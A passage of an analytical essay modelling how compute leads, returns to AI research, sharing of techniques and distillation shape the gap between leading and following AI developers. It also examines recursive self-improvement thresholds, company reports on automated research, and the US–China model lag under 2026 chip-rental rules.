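Without sharing, the follower repeats the leader's history, so its time lag is how long its compute takes to reach the leader's present level. If both expand their compute 4x a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute is 20 months behind, whatever r is. If r = 1, effective compute grows 16x a year. The lag would then be 10 months if the follower got the same efficiency gains as the leader regardless of its own compute.

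### When progress runs away

If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each gain in efficiency adds more research effort than the next gain requires. Progress then speeds up even if compute and staff stay constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguishes it from full automation, which does not produce an acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

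With constant compute, the model's efficiency becomes infinite after

T = 1 / ((λ − β)·g_A)

years, where g_A is the growth rate at the start. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so that r = 2, and the leader's efficiency is growing 3x a year. T is then about three years. A follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would need about 12 years, because its research starts about four times as slowly. To finish first, it would have to start nine years earlier.

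Under runaway growth, a small head start decides the outcome between developers with equal compute. A developer three months ahead has algorithms 2.1 times as efficient as its rival's a year before its own T, 10 times as efficient three months before, and 100 times as efficient one month before. Without runaway growth, the same head start would give a constant, modest advantage.

No real algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so the formula must fail before T. If it fails early, the leader reaches some limit and the follower reaches the same limit later. If it fails late, the leader may have models far beyond anyone else's for months until the follower catches up. IFP warns that this could concentrate power, since one company would be running the best models internally while the public used much weaker ones.

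### How copying pulls the lead back

The model has assumed so far that followers learn nothing from the leader, which has never been true. Suppose a share s of every developer's efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, comes from a pool of techniques that everyone uses, and only the rest comes from its own research. The leader's extra advantage then shrinks, and the ratio of effective compute is

ρ^(1+(1−s)·r)

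The leader's advantage falls from ρ^(1+r) when no efficiency gains are shared (s = 0) to ρ when all of them are (s = 1). With r = 1 and half of the gains shared, a tenfold lead in compute becomes a 32x advantage. Sharing matters even more when AI does the research, because (1−s)·r replaces r in the formula for that case too. With the same tenfold lead and r = 0.8, sharing half of the gains cuts the leader's advantage from 100,000x to 46x.

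DeepSeek's case allows a rough estimate of s. Its founder put its efficiency shortfall at a factor of four, and Epoch AI's guess in January 2025 implied two to three. If the leaders had ten times its compute and r is 1, the model without sharing predicts a shortfall of ten. Shortfalls of two to four correspond to s between about 0.4 and 0.7. But DeepSeek is a single, unusually capable follower, and outsiders can only estimate its compute, so this supports little more than the claim that sharing has mattered a good deal.

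The delay formula also implies a limit on the leader's advantage, as long as the follower gets every technique within a fixed time. But if automated research raised the leader's efficiency gains to 1,000x a year, a half-year delay would turn a tenfold compute lead into an effective lead of over 300x, unless AI also helped followers copy faster.

Epoch AI sees automated research as a wildcard because leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research than their competitors can. This could widen the gap in capability even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and would probably become decisive within a few years.

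### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both have been roughly steady. Tadepalli's own estimate divides efficiency gains of about 2.5x a year by growth in research staff of about 2.4x a year, which gives 1.07 on logarithmic scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both grow about 3x a year, which gives 1.

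Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues from computer chess, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden from image recognition, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from image recognition and language models. The last column of the table applies the formula for research effort proportional to compute, with no sharing.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range | What a tenfold compute lead becomes |
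|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 68x |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Language models | about 1 | – | 100x |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 117x |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 158x |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 182x |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 776x |

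Most of these values are close to 1, the threshold for runaway progress once AI does all the research, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether full automation would lead to runaway progress.

The estimates also depend on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, efficiency gains of 3x a year give r = 1.3, and Ho's best guess of 10x gives 2.7. The study that counted only improvements that help equally at every scale gives about 0.1. Scher's rate of 16x to 60x would give higher values, but it measures only catch-up progress, and r should describe new progress.

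Estimates of r also depend on how research effort is counted. Staff numbers leave out the chips researchers use, which have multiplied faster than the researchers. Counting both makes measured effort grow faster, which lowers r. All the estimates come from a period when developers were learning from one another, so none shows how well one developer would have done alone.

### Can compute stand in for researchers?

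The formulas assume that more compute always means proportionally more research. Whether this holds depends on how well compute and researchers can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a developer short of compute can make up for it with more thinking, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of experiments they can run, and compute limits the pace of research.

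The estimates use 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and σ was estimated from how strongly companies responded by giving each researcher more compute. The result depended on how compute was measured. Measuring it in FLOP gave σ = 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. Measuring it by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

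The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share changed over time, both results could be wrong. They think the second result is more likely to be affected, because the assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant.

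The two versions affect the lead quite differently. If FLOP are what counts and σ is above 1, a company with AI researchers can keep adding more, and progress runs away if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and compute for experiments limits research effort. At r = 1, a 10x lead then becomes 100x, with no runaway. Progress could run away in that case only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

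If research progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the leader's extra compute may give it no research advantage, because a follower that trains smaller models can run as many experiments with the same share of its budget. With equally good staff, both improve their algorithms at the same rate, and the ratio of their effective compute stays at ρ.

Reality probably lies between these cases. Some techniques show their value in tests of any size, and a company with more compute can try more of them. For others, the test's size relative to the final model matters.

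### What the companies report

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic tries to measure how much of its own research AI does by sorting its model research into 378 task categories, weighting each by staff time, and rating how far AI has automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them.

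Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

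The companies have reported other similar results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which the company's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time.

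Even a large automated share limits how much a compute lead can add to research, as long as people have to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, tasks complement each other, so work that only people can do holds up everything else. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited compute can multiply research effort by no more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the ease with which one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, that limit is 2.2x if AI can do 26% of tasks, 5.9x at 50% and about 370x at 90%. Anthropic's index doesn't measure quite the same thing as α. But if α is near 26%, running more AI researchers adds at most about a factor of two to the leader's research effort, and at r = 1 a factor of two to its efficiency.

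This limit could rise quickly. Tadepalli compared METR's time horizons with how long research tasks take people, and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would raise α from 26% to 95%, which would take one to two years at the recent pace of four to seven months per doubling. But part of the horizon's growth comes from larger training runs, so algorithms alone would take longer. METR's simple forecast, cited by IFP, is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028.

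### Is progress already feeding on itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests this by multiplying three numbers. One is the returns to research, which it takes to be 1. Another is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which it puts at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. The last is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the index. If the product, f, exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself, so the threshold is

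1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

more research effort per ECI point.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, which is below 15%. According to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

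The finding that progress is not yet self-sustaining is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be 8% rather than 15%. The average also covers more than a year in which AI's help was growing, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The paper says the effect seems to be getting stronger.

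Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still widens the lead. If research effort is proportional to compute and also rises with a developer's own AI capability, the ratio without sharing is

ρ^((1+r)/(1−f))

With r = 1 and no feedback, a tenfold lead in compute becomes 100x. If each point adds 3% more research effort, f is about 0.2 and the lead becomes about 320x. A follower can therefore lose a lot of ground before f reaches 1, so a government asking whether AI progress will run away needs a different threshold from a follower asking how far behind it will be.

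Tadepalli's answer on whether progress could run away is less reassuring than that of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In his model, a runaway requires the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability to both exceed 1. He estimated 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew many combinations of values from the ranges in the evidence, both conditions held in 49% of them. He doesn't treat this as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span published estimates. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency gains. Progress ran away in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest gains, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, which makes it more likely to overstate the chance of a runaway.

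Other feedback loops could add to the one inside research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes advances that spread between fields of research and extra economic output that pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other fields led to runaway growth within six years. The financial loop also works for a single company, since a leader with better models can earn more and buy more chips.

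IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. This is evidence against a large acceleration in model progress so far, but weaker evidence about future progress, because the companies' automation figures rose most sharply in the same months and better research methods take time to reach a released model.

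### Does the leader run out of ideas first?

A common reply is that the leader has already made the easy improvements and must work harder for each new one, while the follower can still make the easy ones. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy improvements, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer can make each of these only once.

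The model already includes this effect, through β. If ideas never got harder to find, the leader's efficiency would grow faster than the follower's forever, and the ratio between them would have no limit, even with people doing the research. Because ideas do get harder to find, the leader's efficiency growth slows until both grow at the same rate, with the leader's efficiency ahead by a factor of ρ^r. Diminishing returns can therefore shrink the leader's extra advantage almost to nothing, since at r = 0.1 a tenfold compute lead gives a total advantage of only 13x, but the total advantage never falls below ρ.

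The leader may also run into diminishing returns from using so many researchers. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when automation suddenly multiplies them, because a problem has only so many useful parts that researchers can work on at the same time. In the formula, λ would fall as R grew, first for the developer with the most AI researchers. The leader's next million copies would then add less than the follower's first hundred thousand. The essay still predicts that automation will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

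Some gains also have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case where training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If each takes half of the compute, even cutting the cost of that one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. The leader progresses quickly and then stalls, and the follower closes the gap when it reaches the same ceiling or copies the result. Similarly, software that already runs a chip at half its theoretical speed can get at most 2x faster.

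AI may be best at these improvements because a program can quickly check whether a change made the code faster. Checking whether a new model design is better is harder. According to the paper, it is therefore plausible that automated research will first speed up progress in narrow skills, such as optimizing code, while broader abilities improve more slowly. The leader could then gain a large advantage in running models cheaply and a much smaller one in what its best model can do.

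## Has the gap narrowed in practice?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and the lag on the best general measure has risen and fallen without a clear trend. The two countries looked almost level on some popular scores in the summer of 2026, but one of those indexes showed a wide gap by late November. The simple model predicts a roughly constant lag if both sides share efficiency gains and expand their compute at similar rates. But other explanations predict the same, and estimates of the compute ratio range from about 4 to over 30. American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, in force since 19 November 2026, could help separate these explanations, but probably not before mid-2027.

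### The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful scale for comparing models over a long period, because it has no maximum and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the top scores on old ones. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

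That average covers a slow period and a fast one. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI notes that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The best score rose from 126 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year, and then to 159 by April 2026, or about 16 points a year. A one-year lag in the slow period therefore meant a gap of about 3 points, while a four-month lag in the fast period meant a gap of about 5, so the shorter lags since 2024 don't show that Chinese models have come closer in capability.

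For each of five leading Chinese models, the table measures the lag from the release of the first American model that scored at least as high. Most of the scores come from a mid-2026 edition of Epoch AI's data. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates the last score from early benchmark results.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to score as high | Lag | Points behind the best American model |
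|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 months | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 months | at least 4.5 |

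The lag more than doubled in the second half of 2025, when the best Chinese score hardly moved and the best American one rose by 6 points. It then shrank by about two months as Moonshot's Kimi models partly caught up. These movements are no larger than the uncertainty. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 is 11 points wide, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier. Counting from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024, rather than its release four months later, would also add about four months to the lags in the first two rows.

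Epoch AI also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025 and has found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The 8-point average is larger than the gaps in the table because it covers the whole period, including months when the leader has released a new model and the follower has not. The two series also followed different companies at first, because Meta's Llama was among the best open models while Chinese developers were still catching up with it.

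The change in the gap from three months to four is smaller than the difference it makes to match models in another way. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost exactly as high as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. But no American model did noticeably better than GPT-5 until 18 November 2025. Counted from that day, GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind.

### Why other scores show a smaller or larger gap

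In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* bases the latest figure on LiveBench, a collection of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Because LiveBench has a maximum score, a small difference in scores can hide a larger one in reliability. If the missing points represent failures, V4.1 Flash failed about 14% more often. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

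China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) adds a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Percentages are even harder to interpret on rankings where people choose between two models' answers. These rankings usually use Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two models' ratings is meaningful. If the best model were rated 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6%, but people would still prefer its answer just as often.

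The gap between US and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index widened in late 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both had 60 points in August, three fewer than Claude Opus 5. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

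Newer American models account for part of this change, and a new set of tests accounts for the rest. Artificial Analysis changed its evaluations in September, after which even the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 53 points. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Because the gaps of 3 and 18 points come from different tests, the difference between them doesn't measure how far Chinese models fell back.

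Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged differed between two indexes in the same week. On the July 2026 Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but on the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Artificial Analysis gave 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 was strong, and its score has a maximum. The ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is, so a strong model's results on easy tests count for less. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

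Developers also prepare for the best-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that a high place on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects Chinese developers' share prices and ability to raise money. It adds that many companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for benchmarks where they trail. This practice would make a follower look closest to the leader on the most-watched indexes, and American developers have less to gain from it when they already lead.

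The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Mozilla also estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But the projection is doubtful, because METR estimates that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 89 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024, which is faster than either of Mozilla's rates. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

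Other assessments found longer lags. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia, whereas DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general index shows.

No fixed set of tests can settle these differences permanently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. The ECI handles this problem best among the available measures. Its main weakness is that Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds new results. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by almost 2 points between two editions, equivalent to more than a month of progress.

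### Comparing the lag with the compute ratio

If the lag follows from compute, it should match the formula τ = ln ρ / ln g. The table applies the formula to different estimates of the compute ratio, assuming effective compute grows 12x a year, as in the earlier example.

| Estimate | Comparison | Ratio | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2024 | Four American companies and 13 Chinese ones | 4.9 | 7.7 months |
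| Capital spending, 2025 | The same companies | 6.0 | 8.7 months |
| Capital spending, 2026 (planned) | The same companies | 5.3 | 8.1 months |
| Training runs, 2025 | GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 7.2 months |
| Training runs, 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 17 months |
| Institute for Progress (IFP), 2026 | Top developers' AI compute | 16 | 13 months |
| Study cited by Anthropic, 2026 | Both countries, if the US tightens its controls | about 11 | 12 months |

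The figures for individual training runs come from Epoch AI, which calls all three speculative. They show that the size of one run is a poor guide to a country's position. Grok 4 used an estimated 100 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B but scored less than 2 points higher on the ECI, while GPT-5 used about 14 times as much and scored 4 points higher. IFP's ratio for the present is higher than the one Anthropic cites for a future with tighter controls, so the two ratios must measure different things.

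With the ratios from capital spending, the simple model predicts a lag of about eight months, close to the average on the ECI, without assuming any special advantage for followers. But capital spending is a rough proxy for compute, and Chinese companies probably get less compute for their money. With IFP's ratio, the model predicts a lag almost twice as long as the observed one. To explain the shorter observed lag, followers would need something else that multiplies their effective compute by about four, and IFP attributes that gain to distillation.

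We can't tell which account is right from a constant lag, because both predict that the lag stays about the same as long as the compute ratio and the value of distillation do. The changes in the ratio have also been too small to test the formula. Given capital spending, the formula predicts that the lag should have grown by one month from 2024 to 2025 and then shrunk by about half a month. The measured lag moved by several months in half a year, more because of when each company released its models than because of changes in the ratio.

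Up to July 2026, the lag on an index without a maximum score neither kept shrinking nor lengthened year by year. Two other accounts fit this pattern less well. If efficiency gains had made chips unimportant, the lag should have kept shrinking. If leaders' gains had come only from their own research and never reached anyone else, it should have lengthened. The narrowing on LiveBench fits the argument that followers converge with leaders on tests that have a maximum score. Judging by the Artificial Analysis scores, that convergence ends when testers introduce a harder test.

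### What muddies the comparison

Reasoning models gave followers a large gain when it took little extra compute. DeepSeek's R1 used about a fifth more compute than V3. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 5 points higher on the ECI than the March version of V3, which is worth about four months of progress at the frontier. R1 also followed o1 by about four months, matching the shortest lag Epoch AI has measured. If followers can copy the method quickly, a jump like this shortens the lag once, but it is little evidence of how the lag will change afterwards. American developers have since put a large part of their compute into reinforcement learning, so it may be much harder for a follower to get enough compute for the next gain from it.

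Chinese developers also have more compute than official sales provide. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If a leader had 10 times China's compute, leaving out both sources would make the ratio appear to be about 18, and Chinese developers would seem much more efficient than they are.

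American developers have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The blogger scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close to American models in July partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best ones, and guesses that more thorough safety testing could delay American releases by another month. If so, the lag behind the leaders is longer than a comparison of released models shows.

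Chinese developers delay releases for safety too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cybersecurity capabilities. This makes open-weight models lag further behind, but it doesn't change how far Z.ai itself lags.

The backward-looking lag may also understate how long a follower needs. Fitting a trend to ECI scores, scaling01 put Chinese models six months behind in July 2026. But it projected from the same trend that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, because Mythos was well above the American trend. The estimate has a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months and assumes that Chinese developers keep up their recent pace.

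### The American rule on rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies can import, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Commerce Department has now restricted this as well, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by an American law firm. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department also extended its licence requirements for chip shipments to cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,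 Thailand and Brazil.

The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 750 chips, and a run with three times the compute, such as V4-Pro's, would take about 15 months. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model like those of late 2024 without anyone needing a licence, but hardly enough to train a new flagship.

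Early reports describe delays, though many come from unnamed people. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Business Times, covers Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't have caused the original delay, because Z.ai would have had to finish most of the training before it took effect.

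Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it would be an efficiency gain by a developer short of chips. Its effect on the gap would still depend on whether American developers could use the design too.

Moonshot is more exposed, because it prefers to rent its chips abroad. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025. According to a Reuters source, the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Suppose K3 was 5.3 months behind on its release, and no other Chinese model overtakes it. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be about 11 months behind if the interval were six months, and about 17 if it were a year.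 A second source said that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. In July Moonshot had denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's design.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later, Hindustan Times reports. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, but has not confirmed this. Executives have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, although the news is unlikely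 to please Tencent's and Alibaba's shareholders.

Smaller developers lack the other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips that large companies have, and they need new models to attract investors. Some may find other suppliers. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times mentions middlemen who could rent capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Hong Kong reportedly has many H200 chips that Beijing could let in.

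### How much longer could the lag become?

By the formula's rough estimate, if Chinese developers lost the quarter of their compute that they rent abroad and replaced none of it, the compute ratio would rise by a third and the lag would grow by about 1.4 months. Losing the smuggled chips too would bring the increase to about 2.9 months. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware forecast, up from between three and six months, is therefore plausible even if distillation continued as before. Tom's Hardware attributed the increase to distillation becoming harder, and IFP thinks distillation is worth about 6.5 months. If Chinese developers lost the rented compute, the smuggled chips and distillation, a six-month lag would become about 15 months.

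In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese developers, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and acted against distillation. It gives no calculation for this range, but it cites a ratio of 11. With growth of 12x a year, that ratio implies a lead of just under 12 months, the bottom of the range. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 144 at the same growth rate.

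The top of the range also assumes, as Anthropic argues, that more compute lets a developer discover more algorithmic improvements, so an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms. If developers shared no techniques and each expanded its compute 4x a year, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would be about 21 months behind. But techniques have spread fairly quickly so far, and Anthropic's measures would slow only the spread through its models' outputs.

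"Locking in" a lead would also require the ratio to stay high. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, has a small fraction of the speed of Nvidia's Rubin. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply almost 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Both forecasts could be right, because Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly all of a market that is short of chips. Output is therefore a better measure of the gap than market share, and it is growing slowly. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces.

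### What result would favour each side

Models released in the winter of 2026–27 will mostly have trained on chips rented before the rule, so the first useful evidence should come with flagships such as Kimi K4 and DeepSeek's V5. If Chinese models still trail by only five or six months on the ECI in late 2027, after their developers have lost most rented chips and most access to American models' outputs, that would support the view that efficiency can make up for a shortage of compute, and IFP's value for distillation would look too high. A lag that settled at nine to 12 months would support the simple model, in which compute determines the size of the lag and shared efficiency gains preserve it. If the lag kept growing every year while both sides' compute grew at the same rate, that would support Anthropic's argument that compute produces better algorithms.

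A single release won't be enough to judge the gap, since the lag of Chinese models behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has varied by four months within half a year without a change in policy. A short lag would also be weak evidence that efficiency gains had narrowed the gap if American developers were holding back their best models or Chinese companies had found other chips.

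Comparing Chinese developers with each other would remove some of these problems, because they all face the same American frontier. Moonshot depends on rented chips, while Alibaba has a stockpile and its own chip designs. If Moonshot falls behind Alibaba in 2027, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If both fall further behind the frontier by about the same amount, stronger defences against distillation are the better explanation, since Anthropic has accused both companies of relying on distillation.
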